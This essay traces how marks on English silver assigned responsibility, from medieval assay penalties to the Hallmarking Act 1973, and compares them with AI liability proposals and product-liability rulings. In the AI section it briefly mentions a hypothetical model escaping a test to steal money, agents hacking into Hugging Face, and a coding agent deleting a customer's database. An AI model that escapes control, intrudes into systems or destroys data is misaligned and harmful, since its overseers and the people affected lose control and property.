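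In 1725 some goldsmiths asked the wardens to deny the assay to anyone who was not a freeman of the Company. This would have protected their incomes but done nothing for buyers, since more silver would have gone untested. The wardens replied that, according to the Attorney General, the Company could not refuse to mark plate that carried an unfreeman's mark. W. B. had similarly written in the 1670s that even people suspected of having no right to the trade should have their silver tested until a court convicted them. After 1725 immigrants had less need to borrow a freeman's mark, and their silver became easier to trace to them.

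Some silver carried no mark to show who was answerable for it. In 1726 an exporter named Robert Dingley had a large cargo of silver ready for Russia, including 4,108 ounces without marks. De Lamerie had supplied about half of the unmarked silver. When the Company's officials came to inspect the cargo, Dingley kept them busy in the Vine Tavern while the ship was loaded and sent off. De Lamerie's career did not suffer for long, and he became a warden of the Company in the 1740s.

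### Rundell's and Paul Storr

Silver that suppliers made for Parker and Wakelin carried the retailer's mark. Rundell, Bridge and Rundell, the royal goldsmiths of the early nineteenth century, instead used the mark of the man who ran the workshop, and their most famous silver has Paul Storr's mark.

Storr registered a mark from Dean Street, Soho, in August 1807, according to Smartify's *Writing Set*. The British Antique Dealers' Association's *Paul Storr six bottle cruet* explains that he became a partner in Rundell's in 1811 but insisted on keeping his own mark and control of his workshop. He left in 1819, and Christie's dates Philip Rundell's own mark to after that, so the firm sold silver under Storr's mark for most of its best years.

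Royal Collection Trust's *Centrepiece (part of The Grand Service)* describes a pair of silver-gilt centrepieces as produced by Rundell's at Storr's workshop. If the metal had been poor, the authorities would have traced it to Storr by the mark, but the royal household would surely have complained to Rundell's first. In the 1670s, W. B. likewise advised ordinary buyers to return a bad piece to the seller and ask for their money back, and to go to the wardens or to court only if the seller refused. He thought that fewer than one seller in twenty would. A buyer who remembered the shop could do all this without reading the mark.

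Storr could check what he marked more easily than Parker and Wakelin could, because the silver came from a workshop he ran. But he employed other people, so his mark, like de Lamerie's, does not prove that he made a particular dish himself.

Some retailers struck their own mark over the maker's. On some candlesticks of the 1770s, the mark of the London goldsmith John Carter covers that of the Sheffield firm that made them. Carter could test a finished candlestick, but he had not seen it made. If it proved bad, a searcher would have gone to Carter, who had sold it and could hardly deny his own mark. The searcher might never have found the Sheffield firm unless Carter named it or the old mark showed through. A retailer who struck over a mark therefore took on more of the risk in practice, even if the law had not changed anyone's liability.

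### From maker to sponsor

Collectors caused much of the later confusion about who made a piece. Hartop explains that when Victorian scholars identified the initials in the marks, they treated the marks like signatures on paintings. De Lamerie was so famous that an 1861 exhibition catalogue credited him with a flask from the reign of William III, which ended when de Lamerie was about 13. As late as 1930, the historian Joan Evans wrote that any history of the craft between 1680 and 1775 must chiefly concern Huguenot smiths. Later writers mostly listed works under the famous names.

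The Wickes ledgers made this approach hard to defend, because they listed workmen whose marks were not on the silver. "Sponsor's mark" fitted the evidence better, and the *Hallmarking Act 1973* made it the legal term. But the old term survived. In 2006 Alcorn described use of the new term as growing but still not widespread, and the Assay Offices of Great Britain still refer to the "sponsor's or maker's mark" in their guidance.

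The maker's mark was renamed the sponsor's mark because it could not prove who had made a piece. The change did much less to weaken the idea that the mark's owner was responsible for the work. A sponsor ordinarily takes responsibility for another person's work, which fairly describes Parker and Wakelin. If the complaint of 1715 was true, de Lamerie took responsibility for the foreigners' plate only until it had passed the assay.

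The old term "maker's mark" was still used in Parliament in April 1973, during the Commons debate on *Sponsors' marks*. Jerry Wiggin, the MP in charge of the hallmarking bill, explained that some tiny manufacturers made too few articles to justify registering a mark, so the assay offices struck a standard mark of their own for them. Wiggin called this a "maker's mark", although it leads back to the office that tested the article, which neither made it nor sold it.

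## What does the mark commit a firm to in Britain today?

A firm that registers a sponsor's mark in Britain gives an assay office its name and address and accepts that the office may destroy its goods if they fail the test. It does not promise to compensate anyone. The penalties in the Hallmarking Act 1973 fall mainly on traders who sell gold or silver without a hallmark. A buyer of substandard metal has to rely on the law of sale, which applies with or without a sponsor's mark.

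### From registration to hallmark

Suppose a jewellery designer in Leeds orders 200 silver bangles from a workshop in Birmingham and wants to sell them to shops under her own mark. Each bangle weighs 40 grams, well above the 7.78-gram threshold for hallmarking silver. She has never made a bangle, but the British Hallmarking Council's *Principles and Guidance on Sponsors’ Marks, Logos and Town Marks* (2013) includes designers among those who can be sponsors.

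An applicant first registers a mark with the assay office she plans to use. The British Hallmarking Council's *Regulation Number 2* (1974) and its companion rules require her to declare her full name, her business name and address, her private address and the nature of her business. A company must name all its directors and its secretary, and an applicant from abroad must name an agent in the United Kingdom who can accept notices. The applicant must also send the office all the punches she intends to use, so that it can approve and record them. The registration lasts ten years and is renewable.

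Until 2013 a sponsor's mark had to include the sponsor's initials. A government order, *2013 No. 251* (2013), removed that requirement, and a sponsor can now register a trade mark instead. The sponsor must undertake in writing that it has authority to use the trade mark, but the assay office need not check who owns it. The register is therefore better evidence of who applied for a mark than of who owns the brand.

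The designer, or the workshop with her permission, strikes the mark before sending the bangles in. She can also arrange for the office to strike it. Anyone who strikes a sponsor's mark without authority commits an offence, for which the *Hallmarking Act 1973* set a maximum of two years in prison. The maximum for making a counterfeit punch with intent to deceive was ten years. These offences protect the designer as well as the public, because investigators could otherwise trace a stranger's bad silver to her. She cannot leave her mark off, because an article with all the official marks but no sponsor's mark is legally unhallmarked.

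The office checks that the bangles are close to finished and that no parts are missing. If it is satisfied that they are all meant to be the same fineness, it can do a single assay for the whole parcel. Bangles that reach 925 get the official marks for sterling. If they are 850, the designer may still be able to sell them, since the lowest standard for silver is now 800 and the office can mark them as 800. A London goldsmith who sold 850 silver in 1423 risked paying double its value, but one today can sell it legally if she describes it correctly.

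She risks much more if a bangle comes out below 800. The office can then break that bangle and every other article in the parcel before returning them, so one bangle at 780 could lead it to break all 200. She would still have the silver, but if the work on each bangle had cost £30, she would lose £6,000. If the office suspects that an article conceals base metal, it can cut the article open and, if the suspicion proves right, break it and keep the metal.

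The office does not have to find out whether the designer or the workshop caused the problem. The designer bears the loss of the broken bangles and has to recover the money from the workshop under whatever contract they made. To that extent a sponsor is responsible for other people's work, but only to the assay office and only before the goods are on sale.

The rules also give sponsors one duty that lasts until the goods go on sale. Some hollow silver articles, such as candlesticks, contain a filling that makes them heavier, so a buyer who weighed one could overestimate the silver in it. These articles must therefore carry the word "filled", and the British Hallmarking Council makes the sponsor responsible for this.

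### What happens if someone alters the article?

The hallmark is valid only for the article that the office tested. If a shop replaces the clasp on one of the new bangles without an assay office's written consent, the shop commits an offence and the law treats the bangle as unhallmarked. The designer has not committed the offence, though her mark is still on the bangle. The Act also forbids anyone to remove or deface her mark without consent.

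The rules for second-hand silver are looser. A repairer can add up to 5 grams of silver of at least the same fineness, if the addition is no more than half the article's weight and the article keeps its character and use. Turning a fork into a bracelet breaks the last condition, but the Assay Offices of Great Britain permit it if the jeweller submits the bracelet before selling it. An office then inspects the old hallmark and issues a numbered certificate, and the number goes on the bracelet. The bracelet may carry the mark of a cutlery firm that never made jewellery, so the certificate is a better guide than the sponsor's mark to who last had the piece checked.

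### Who commits the main offence?

The main offence applies to anyone, not just sponsors. A person commits it if, in the course of a trade or business, they describe an unhallmarked article as gold, silver, platinum or palladium, or supply or offer to supply an unhallmarked article described in that way. Having such an article in stock for sale counts as offering to supply it. If the designer sends her bangles to a shop unhallmarked and both she and the shop call them silver, both have broken the law. She is guilty because she supplied them, whether or not she has registered a mark.

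A shop that sells an unhallmarked bangle as silver commits the offence even if the bangle is sterling, so the prosecution does not have to prove that the metal was bad. If a bangle has a genuine hallmark but later proves to be below standard, the shop that sold it has not committed the offence unless someone had improperly altered the bangle. The medieval offence was different because it punished goldsmiths for the metal itself.

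The Act allows for sellers who have been misled. Suppose a wholesaler tells a shop that a silver bracelet made last year dates from the 1930s. Silver from before 1950 needs no hallmark if it is at least 800 fine, so the shop sells the bracelet without one. The shop has a defence if it believed the wholesaler and could not have discovered the truth with reasonable diligence. The wholesaler is guilty if the offence was due to its act or default, whether or not anyone prosecutes the shop. Blame can thus pass up the supply chain to the firm at fault, as it would here, without any mark on the bracelet. Company directors can also be guilty if they connived at an offence or if it resulted from their neglect.

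Local Trading Standards officers have to enforce these rules. They can make test purchases, enter premises and seize goods, much as the London wardens once did. However, the government's guidance *Trading Standards* admits that councillors often give the work a low priority. Few people complain, partly because buyers don't realise they have been cheated, but the guidance warns officers that they will find offences if they look.

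### Whom can a disappointed buyer sue?

A customer pays a shop £200 for one of the bangles, which carries a 925 mark. Two years later a test shows the silver is only 850. Perhaps someone forged the hallmark, or replaced part of the bangle after the office tested it.

The buyer's obvious claim is against the shop. The Consumer Rights Act 2015 makes a trader responsible to consumers for goods that do not match their description, even if the trader was honest and careful. The buyer is too late for the automatic refund, which is normally available for only 30 days, but she can ask for a replacement and, if that fails, for some or all of her money back. The shop can then claim against whoever supplied the bangle, because the Sale of Goods Act 1979 puts a similar term into contracts between businesses. If the designer supplied it in that state, she may well bear the loss through these two contracts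 of sale, neither of which depends on her mark.

If the shop has gone out of business, the customer has no contract to rely on with the designer, even though the designer's mark is on the bangle. A negligence claim would probably fail too, since English courts seldom let a buyer recover from a manufacturer merely because a product is worth less than the buyer paid. An argument that the mark was the designer's personal promise about the metal also looks weak, because the fineness mark beside it belongs to the assay office. A customer who paid by credit card would do better to claim from the card company. Statute usually makes it liable along with the seller for purchases between £100 and £30,000, although it did not make, test or mark the goods.

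The *Hallmarking Act 1973* offers the customer little help. It provides for damages only when an assay office cuts open an honest article or wrongly cancels a genuine mark, and the office pays them. A criminal court can order a convicted trader to compensate a victim, but that power comes from general sentencing law. The official advice for buyers, *Hallmarking in the UK* (2019), refers anyone in a dispute with a seller to Citizens Advice and does not mention the sponsor. It also warns that legal rights are hard to enforce against a trader abroad.

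If a badly made clasp on the bangle cuts the customer's wrist, she may be able to sue a firm she never dealt with, because the Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers strictly liable for injuries that defective products cause. The Act also covers some importers and firms that present themselves as the producer by putting their name on a product, which could include a sponsor. But it excludes damage to the product itself, so she cannot use it to claim for the missing silver. The hallmark does not show that a bangle is safe to wear, and the Chartered Trading Standards Institute's *Hallmarking* (2025) points traders to separate controls on nickel, lead and cadmium in jewellery.

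### The convention's responsibility mark

The international hallmarking convention requires the same stamp but calls it a "responsibility mark", which identifies the manufacturer or importer. The Hallmarking Convention's *Convention on the Control and Marking of Articles of Precious Metals* (2025) lists 22 member countries, including the United Kingdom. Their assay offices can strike a Common Control Mark, which the other members accept without testing the article again. Manufacturers can choose whether to ask for it.

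A Portuguese firm that wants to sell gold chains in Britain can register its responsibility mark and have the chains tested in Portugal, without also registering in Britain. Under *The Hallmarking (International Convention) Order 2002* (2002), its Portuguese mark counts as a sponsor's mark in British law. This saves the firm time and money, but a British officer tracing a bad chain has to consult a Portuguese register.

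Sheffield Assay Office's *Convention Marks* treats a responsibility mark as simply the mark of the manufacturer or sponsor. The convention covers only the checking of metal content, not health, safety or anything else about the article, although the mark's name suggests that its owner has accepted liability. The treaty text in the Austrian Parliament's *Convention on the Control and Marking* requires member states to penalise anyone who alters or obliterates the mark after an assay office has added the Common Control Mark. This keeps the firm identifiable, but a buyer needs some other law to get money from the firm.

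### The American stamp

The United States has no compulsory assay, and a jeweller there can sell a gold ring without a stamp. But a firm that stamps a ring "14K", or a spoon "sterling", must add its own name or a trade mark that it has registered or applied to register. In 1961 Congress added this requirement to the National Gold and Silver Stamping Act of 1906. The name shows who is making the claim about the metal, since no independent office has confirmed it.

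American law also allows sterling silver to fall up to 4 parts per thousand below 925, or 10 parts if the test includes the solder. British law allows no shortfall, and the 1973 Act treated any overstatement of fineness, however slight, as false.

The biggest difference is in who can sue. Since 1970, customers, competitors and later purchasers of an article have been able to sue a firm that breaks the American stamping law for damages and legal fees. If the Leeds designer had stamped her name and "sterling" on an 850 bangle in the United States, a customer could sue her directly even if the shop that sold it had closed. Competitors' right to sue may matter even more, because a rival jeweller can test a suspicious bangle cheaply and has a good reason to do so, while most customers will never test theirs.

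A British customer is less likely than an American one to receive a substandard bangle, because an independent office has tested the parcel. But the American customer has a better claim against the firm whose name is on the bangle, because Congress created a right to sue. Parliament could attach a similar right to the sponsor's mark without changing the stamp.

For now, the British mark puts more commercial than legal pressure on its owner. Assay Office London's *Case for Hallmarking* compares it to a painter's signature and says it allows makers to become brands. If a bangle disappoints a customer and the shop that sold it has closed, a designer who wants to sell more bangles may well give a refund, because the customer can see the designer's mark on it. A designer who has retired, or who trades under a new mark, has much less reason to pay.

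## Does an independent test relieve the maker of liability?

Passing an official test apparently did not relieve medieval goldsmiths of liability. From 1423, a goldsmith whose silver had passed still risked a penalty if it later proved bad, and so did the official who had tested it. Some recent American proposals would instead protect an AI developer from certain lawsuits once it had passed a private body's audit or published enough about its model, and none of them would make a careless auditor pay the victim.

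### The tester's share of the risk

Under the act of 1423, the keeper of the touch, who struck the leopard's head on London silver, owed double the value of any piece he had marked that was not as fine as sterling. The notes on the goldsmiths' laws in Isaac Newton's papers, published by The Newton Project, add "so shall the workman", which suggests that the goldsmith owed the same amount again.

The second penalty made bribery less attractive. On a 20-ounce cup of 850 silver, cheating saved 1.5 ounces, so the goldsmith could not profitably offer the keeper more than that to pass the cup. If anyone found out, each man would owe 37 ounces. Together they would break even at a detection rate of about 2%, half the rate for a goldsmith who cheated alone.

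In 1477, Parliament made the goldsmiths' craft a guarantor for the keeper and the worker. McKinley's *The Date Letter on English Hallmarked Silver* quotes the clause, which applied on the "non-sufficiency of the said Keeper and Worker". That seems to mean that neither man could afford the penalty. The craft then owed the money, and a complainant could sue for it as a debt. A royal charter of 1462 had already made the craft a corporation that people could sue, according to The Goldsmiths' Company's *Our History*.

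The Company now needed to know which wardens had been in charge when a bad piece passed. McKinley explains that the Company began to strike a letter of the alphabet, called the "Warden's Mark" or the "Assayer's Mark", on every tested piece and changed the letter when new wardens took office. When Thomas Keeling replaced the warden Richard Rogers in 1567–8, the Company added a dot below that year's letter k. Collectors use the letters to date old silver, but Parliament did not give the letters that purpose until 1697. A cup from 1480 thus had two marks, which identified the goldsmith responsible for the metal and the wardens responsible for the test.

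Parliament revived the act of 1477 for 20 years in 1487 and for another 20 in 1553, so the Company's liability may have lapsed for much of the time between.

### Did passing the assay protect the goldsmith?

The wording of the acts of 1423 and 1477 suggests that the workman remained liable for silver even after the keeper had passed it. This fits the act of 1363, under which a goldsmith was responsible for a mark that he added after the assay.

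The act of 1576 is harder to interpret. It reduced the forfeit to the plate's single value. As usually printed, it also made the wardens and the Company pay that value if deceit was found in plate they had passed, and it did not repeat the rule that the workman had to pay too. A goldsmith could have argued that the Company's payment replaced his own. But the act also forbade him to sell silver below the standard, with no exception for silver that had passed. No well-known case settles the point. A goldsmith who had hidden base metal from the assayer could hardly have relied on the result, but one who had submitted an honest-looking cup and got it back marked with a leopard's head would have had a much better argument.

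A draft scheme in Newton's papers would have settled the question. According to The Newton Project, the wardens and the Company would "also" have forfeited when marked plate proved bad. To check the assayers, the Queen's assay master would have tested the scrapings they kept from silver they had passed, perhaps once a year for London and every four years for other cities. The Company would have paid for any shortfall.

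Assayers did make mistakes. In 1773 the Goldsmiths' Company opposed plans for new assay offices in Birmingham and Sheffield. The London Assay Office says that a House of Commons committee found errors at the Company's office and supported the new offices. The Company had to pay the London trade's legal fees as well as its own.

A modern assay office runs a different legal risk, that of wrongly cancelling a mark. Section 7 of the *Hallmarking Act 1973* lets it cancel a mark that no assay office lawfully struck, or that has become false because someone altered the article. The office owes damages if it cancels a genuine mark on an unaltered article or obliterates one from before 22 December 1854, but it has a defence if it had reasonable cause for its mistake.

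The keeper in 1423 had to pay for passing bad silver. Section 7 makes an office pay if it spoils good marks, but gives a buyer nothing if the office passes an 850 silver bangle as sterling. A tester who considered only these penalties would have been strict in 1423 and would be lenient today, though a modern office also has a reputation to protect. Older law also gave owners some protection. The Irish *Plate Assay Act, 1783* required the goldsmiths' company in Dublin to compensate anyone whose gold ware its office damaged in marking.

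### Dean Ball's safe harbour

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes protecting American developers from lawsuits in exchange for outside supervision. A government commission would license several private bodies, and each would publish its own safety and security standards. A developer could choose one of these bodies or stay out of the scheme. The chosen body would certify the developer if it met the standards, then audit it once a year.

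The certificate would give the developer a safe harbour from tort claims (civil claims for injury or loss) over harm that other people caused by misusing its models. The private body could withdraw this protection from a developer that broke its rules. The commission would review each body periodically and could revoke its licence for negligence.

Suppose a fraudster uses a certified model to impersonate a bank and steals $200,000 from a retired couple. They can sue the fraudster, if they can find him, but not the developer, even if it carelessly left out a safeguard that would have stopped the fraud. They can sue the developer if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. They can also sue if the developer was running the model itself when the model escaped from a test and stole the money. The safe harbour would therefore not have helped OpenAI when its agents hacked into Hugging Face.

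The outcome is less clear in a case like PocketOS, where a coding agent deleted a customer's database. Anthropic was not running the agent, so this was not its own use of the model. But nobody seems to have misused the agent either. A court would have to decide whether "misuse" includes giving an agent an ordinary task in a badly secured system.

Ball mainly argues that AI will be a platform for most other activity, like electricity or the telephone. Victims of telephone fraud cannot sue the phone company, and he thinks no firm could afford to pay for everything people do with machine intelligence. He also doubts that the courts would handle AI liability well. He cites estimates that only about half of the money awarded in American tort cases reaches victims, compared with about 85% under the separate federal scheme for vaccine injuries. Judges and juries without technical expertise would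 write the first safety standards, in the order that accidents happened.

Victims also tend to sue whoever has the most money. Ball's example is Manus, an agent that a Chinese startup built using models from Alibaba and Anthropic. If Manus had harmed someone, he argues, Anthropic would have been the easiest target however little it had contributed.

The comparison with the phone company is open to doubt, because a phone company can do little about what its customers say to each other, while a developer can train a model to refuse some requests and, if it runs the model itself, can watch for fraud. Ball lists both safeguards among the tasks for which only the developer can take primary responsibility. That is a reason to keep the developer under pressure. Ball replies that the private body would supply that pressure before anyone was hurt. The scheme then depends heavily on how good that body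 is.

The safe harbour also benefits a careless developer much more than a careful one, if the certifier failed to notice the carelessness. The careless developer avoids a claim it ought to have lost. A developer that took reasonable care should win a negligence case anyway, so the certificate saves it only the expense of a lawsuit and the risk of a mistaken verdict.

Ball offers a milder version that would deal with much of this problem. A court would presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, but the retired couple could try to prove otherwise. He expects some developers would then choose not to be certified. In another version, the full protection would end once the damage reached a threshold, such as $500 million of property damage. That would not help a couple who lost $200,000, who are probably more typical of the people who would need to sue.

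Developers might also choose the most lenient certifier. Ball's answer is a form of collective punishment: if one developer's model did serious harm because its certifier was lax, the commission could revoke the certifier's licence, and every developer it had certified would lose protection. Developers would therefore have a reason to avoid a certifier known to be lax. Members of the Goldsmiths' Company faced a similar risk after 1477, since they stood to pay if their own official passed substandard silver.

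Ball admits that this is a blunt instrument. If three of the largest developers used the same certifier, a commission that revoked its licence would expose all three to lawsuits because of one firm's failure, so officials might prefer to overlook the problem. Revocation would not by itself pay the couple anything. Requiring certifiers to deposit money in advance to compensate victims of their mistakes would be closer to the guarantee of 1477.

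### The RISE Act

In June 2025, Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming introduced the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act*. Under the bill, a developer would gain immunity by publishing information about its model, and nobody would have to test the model or check the information.

Before releasing a product, the developer would publish a model card describing the training data, test results, intended uses and limitations. It would also publish the instructions that shape the product's behaviour, including any hidden text that the model receives before a user's question. It could black out trade secrets unrelated to safety if it explained each omission in writing. It would also have to give professionals clear documentation of the product's known failures and suitable uses.

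The developer would then be immune from civil claims over the product's errors when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, used it to serve a client. The immunity would override state law. It would not cover recklessness, wilful misconduct, fraud or knowing misrepresentation.

If a doctor asks an AI tool for a dose, gets one that is ten times too high and prescribes it, an injured patient can sue the doctor but not the developer. The bill also counts any firm that sells the product under its own name as a developer. So the company that trained the model and the company that turned it into a medical tool could both be immune if each had met the conditions, and only the doctor would have to pay.

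The developer would have 30 days to update its documents after releasing a new version or discovering a serious new way the product could fail. If it discovered the dosing error on 1 March, it would have until 31 March to warn doctors. A patient injured on 20 March could not sue over the delay unless it amounted to recklessness or worse. A patient injured on 10 April could sue if the developer had still not updated its documents and an update would have prevented the injury.

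Lummis denied that this was blanket immunity. Her office's *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025) presents the bill as a way to give developers predictable rules while professionals remain responsible for their advice. This makes some sense, because a doctor is supposed to notice an absurd dose, usually has insurance, and can refuse to use a tool whose documentation looks poor. PYMNTS noted that the relief was limited to professional use, so a person who took medical advice directly from a chatbot would keep any claim against its developer.

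The weakness is that doctors can catch only some errors. A doctor may notice a dose ten times the usual one but miss a subtly wrong reading of a scan, and the doctor or the doctor's insurer would pay for both errors. A general warning that the tool sometimes misreads scans would cost the developer very little to publish and would not tell the doctor which reading was wrong. VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* predicted arguments over the bill's details, with industry seeking more freedom to redact and public-interest groups shorter disclosure deadlines.

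Under American law on precious metals, a customer can sue the jeweller whose name accompanies a false "14K" stamp. Under the RISE Act, by contrast, a customer would lose a claim if the developer published a description of its product.

The bill tracker at AIP, a physics organisation that follows science policy, lists no co-sponsors for the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* and no action since its introduction. The bill will lapse when the present Congress ends in January 2027 unless it passes first.

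An Illinois bill, apparently the one OpenAI backed, offered a similar exchange for much larger disasters. The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* would protect a developer from liability for "critical harm", which means at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of property damage. The developer would have to publish a safety protocol, follow it before releasing the model, and publish a report on its tests. The protection would not cover harm that the developer caused intentionally or recklessly. Ball's threshold would remove protection as the damage grew, whereas this bill would protect a developer at $1 billion of property damage but not at $900 million.

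### Audits without immunity

Illinois enacted a different bill, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* records votes of 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House. The law applies mainly to developers of the largest models with annual revenue above $500 million. These firms must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). California and New York already required published plans, but the law firm Akerman points out that neither state had a clear way to verify that developers followed them.

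Under the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), the auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can see the unredacted documents, but the developer may require them to be read on its premises and may restrict note-taking. The auditor then reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law and describes any material failures. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

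A clean audit report gives the developer no immunity. The act preserves other duties and does not "limit any rights or remedies under existing law". If the retired couple had a negligence claim against the developer before the audit, they would still have it afterwards. Whichever side the report favoured would probably cite it as evidence about whether the developer took reasonable care. But the act gives the couple no new right to sue over a breach of its rules. Only the state's Attorney General can seek penalties for a breach, which reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

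A federal discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would combine private certifiers much like Ball's with ordinary liability. According to the *Frequently Asked Questions* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, every large developer would have to hire a licensed body to judge whether its plan reduced catastrophic risks to an acceptable level. Victims would keep their common-law claims, including claims for defective products. So a government can license private certifiers without offering immunity. The comparison is limited because the draft would require developers to join, whereas Ball wanted to attract them and let his scheme compete with existing law.

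### Who pays for a wrong audit?

SB 315 requires the lead auditor to sign the report, much as the Goldsmiths' Company's letter identified the wardens in office. But the act's penalties apply to developers, and it sets none for an auditor who misses a serious breach. A 2025 California bill, AB 1405, would have gone a little further by forbidding AI auditors to knowingly make material misrepresentations, according to a California Legislature analysis. An auditor who was merely careless would not have broken that rule.

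A victim could sue a careless auditor for negligence, but English courts have been reluctant to allow such claims. In 1986 a surveyor let a damaged cargo ship, the *Nicholas H*, sail after temporary repairs. He worked for a classification society, a private body that inspects ships and certifies their condition. The ship sank within days with about $6 million of cargo. A legal limit protected the shipowner from most of the claim, so the cargo owners sued the society for the rest. The House of Lords rejected their claim in 1995, even assuming the surveyor had been careless. Most of the judges worried that liability would make such societies more defensive and add another layer of insurance. American courts might decide an AI case differently, especially if someone had been hurt.

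Who should pay depends partly on who could prevent the harm and partly on who has the money. If a flaw in a model has a 1% chance of causing $100 million of losses, the expected loss is $1 million. An auditor could find the flaw with extra tests that cost $80,000, and the developer could then fix it for $400,000. The flaw is worth finding and fixing because the total cost of $480,000 is less than the expected loss.

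If the developer is liable, it has good reason to pay for both the tests and the repair, because together they cost $480,000, less than the $1 million in liability for accidents. It therefore wants an auditor who will find the flaw. The auditor has less at stake, but a lenient test is unlikely to please a client that will have to pay for accidents.

Holding only the auditor liable can leave flaws unfound or unrepaired. An audit firm with $5 million can't lose more than $5 million, so its expected loss from the flaw is at most $50,000, which is less than the cost of the extra tests. Even a richer auditor could only refuse to pass the model, and the developer would repair it only if a pass was worth more than the repair. A developer protected from liability would also have a reason to hide problems from the auditor, since the auditor would pay for any harm they caused.

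If the developer and the auditor are both liable, the developer keeps its reason to fix the flaw and the auditor has some reason to look for it. The victim can also sue the second firm if the first is bankrupt. Auditors would charge more, and some might refuse to examine the riskiest models or demand that the developer cover their losses. Liability was shared in roughly this way after 1477, when the worker and the keeper were both at risk and the Company paid if they could not. An insurer or a compulsory bond could similarly pay when a small audit firm could not.

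If neither is liable, a lax audit saves the developer and auditor $480,000 between them and leaves the public with the $1 million of expected loss. Ball's scheme comes close to this for ordinary carelessness, because the couple could not sue the developer and the certifier would risk its licence rather than its money. The certifier would do the tests only if it thought that it might lose its licence for missing the flaw and that the licence was worth enough. With the same 1% chance of disaster, and certain revocation if it happened, the licence would have to be worth more than $8 million to justify $80,000 of tests.

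## When does a name on a product make its owner liable?

A firm that puts its name on another firm's product can be liable for injuries the product causes, as if it had made the product. Lawyers call such a firm an apparent manufacturer. This rule is the closest modern counterpart to a mark that carries liability, because the name alone can be enough for an injured person to sue the firm. A new EU directive applies the rule to software, including AI, from 9 December 2026. The directive will help people injured by an AI product much more than people who only lose money.

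### The rule in Britain and the United States

Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987 implemented a European directive. It extends strict liability for defective products to anyone who, by putting a name or trade mark on a product, "has held himself out to be the producer".

Suppose a supermarket sells a kettle under its own brand, and the handle snaps, spilling hot water that scalds a customer. She can sue the supermarket without finding out which factory made the kettle or whether anyone was careless. She has to prove that the kettle was defective and that the defect caused her injury. She can also claim for a carpet ruined by the water if the damage comes to more than £275, but she cannot claim for the kettle itself.

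A sponsor's mark alone might not trigger the rule. If a bangle's clasp cut a customer, the Leeds designer could argue that her stamped initials did not hold her out as the producer, because by law the mark shows only "the manufacturer or sponsor". She would find it harder to argue the same about her brand name on the box.

The Act also fits AI poorly because it covers goods and electricity, and lawyers doubt that it covers software that a customer downloads or uses online. The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, began reviewing product liability in 2025.

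American courts often follow the Restatements of Torts, summaries of the common law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, academics and practising lawyers. Under section 400 of the second Restatement (1965), a firm that "puts out as his own product" something another firm made has the same liability as the manufacturer. According to the commentary, adding "made for" to the label does not usually help, because a casual reader will notice the big name and miss the small print. A seller can avoid this liability if the label clearly shows who made the product and that the seller only distributes it.

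The third Restatement (1998) keeps the rule in section 14 but limits it to firms that sell or distribute the product. A company that only licenses its logo to a manufacturer is outside the rule, unless it takes a substantial part in designing, making or distributing the goods. Many American plaintiffs do not need section 14, because most states hold ordinary sellers strictly liable for defective products. The section matters most in states whose laws protect shops that did not make what they sold.

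Courts can disagree about what a buyer would infer from the same name. In 1968 the drug company Pfizer bought Quigley, which made asbestos products for steelworks and shipyards, and Pfizer's name and logo later appeared alongside Quigley's. In 2016 a Maryland appeal court took the view of an industrial buyer and refused to treat Pfizer as the apparent manufacturer. In 2018 Washington's Supreme Court let a similar claim go ahead because a jury could find that ordinary buyers would have relied on Pfizer's name. AI products raise the same difficulty. A company that buys a customer-service agent probably knows whose model it uses, but the customers who talk to the agent may know only the name on the screen.

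### Philips and the coffee machine

European law is stricter about names. The leading case is *Keskinäinen Vakuutusyhtiö Fennia v Koninklijke Philips NV* (2022), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union. It began with a fire in Finland. The fire department found that a Philips Saeco coffee machine, which a consumer had bought the day before, had started the fire. Fennia, the consumer's insurer, paid out €58,879.10 and sued Philips to recover the money.

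Philips replied that it had not made the machine, which its subsidiary Saeco had manufactured in Romania. The machine carried the Philips and Saeco logos, both trade marks owned by Philips, but the official safety marking showed Saeco's logo and an address in Italy. Fennia won in the first Finnish court and lost on appeal. Finland's Supreme Court then asked the European court whether a firm whose trade mark is on a product must also present itself as the producer in some other way before it can be liable.

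The court ruled that the trade mark was enough to make its owner liable. A firm that puts its name on a product, or lets someone else do so, gives the impression that it helped to make the product or takes responsibility for it. The firm is "effectively using" its reputation to attract customers, which the court thought justified making it liable. The consumer could claim the full amount from either company, however Philips and Saeco divided responsibility between themselves.

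The Finnish judges had suggested that liability should fall on whoever was best placed to prevent such fires. This is a serious argument, since a brand owner that never enters the factory may be unable to spot a faulty heating element. The European court considered the point irrelevant because several firms can be liable at once, so nobody has to decide which was best placed. A brand owner can also choose its suppliers and demand an indemnity from them, which someone buying a coffee machine cannot do.

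Under the *Fennia* rule, a buyer injured by one of the candlesticks that John Carter overstruck in the 1770s could have sued Carter without having to find the Sheffield makers.

### A supplier called Ford

A firm can be liable because of the name on a product even if it did not put the name there. In July 2001 an Italian driver bought a Ford from a dealer called Stracciari, and that December an airbag failed in an accident. Ford's German company had built the car, and Ford Italia, another company in the group, had supplied it to the dealer. The driver sued Stracciari and Ford Italia, but not the German company.

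Ford Italia argued that it was only a supplier and that its invoice had identified the German manufacturer. It lost twice in the Italian courts. Italy's highest civil court then asked whether a supplier could be an apparent manufacturer just because it shared a name with the maker and the trade mark on the car.

In *Ford Italia SpA v ZP and Stracciari SpA* (2024), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a supplier could be liable as a producer if its name matched the badge on the product, even if the manufacturer had attached the badge. The supplier still benefited from the match, which gave a buyer the same confidence as buying from the manufacturer. Ford Italia could still use national law to seek the money from the German manufacturer. The driver waited almost 23 years after the accident for the ruling.

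Stracciari sold Fords, but the ruling's reasoning did not make it a producer because nothing in its name matched the badge.

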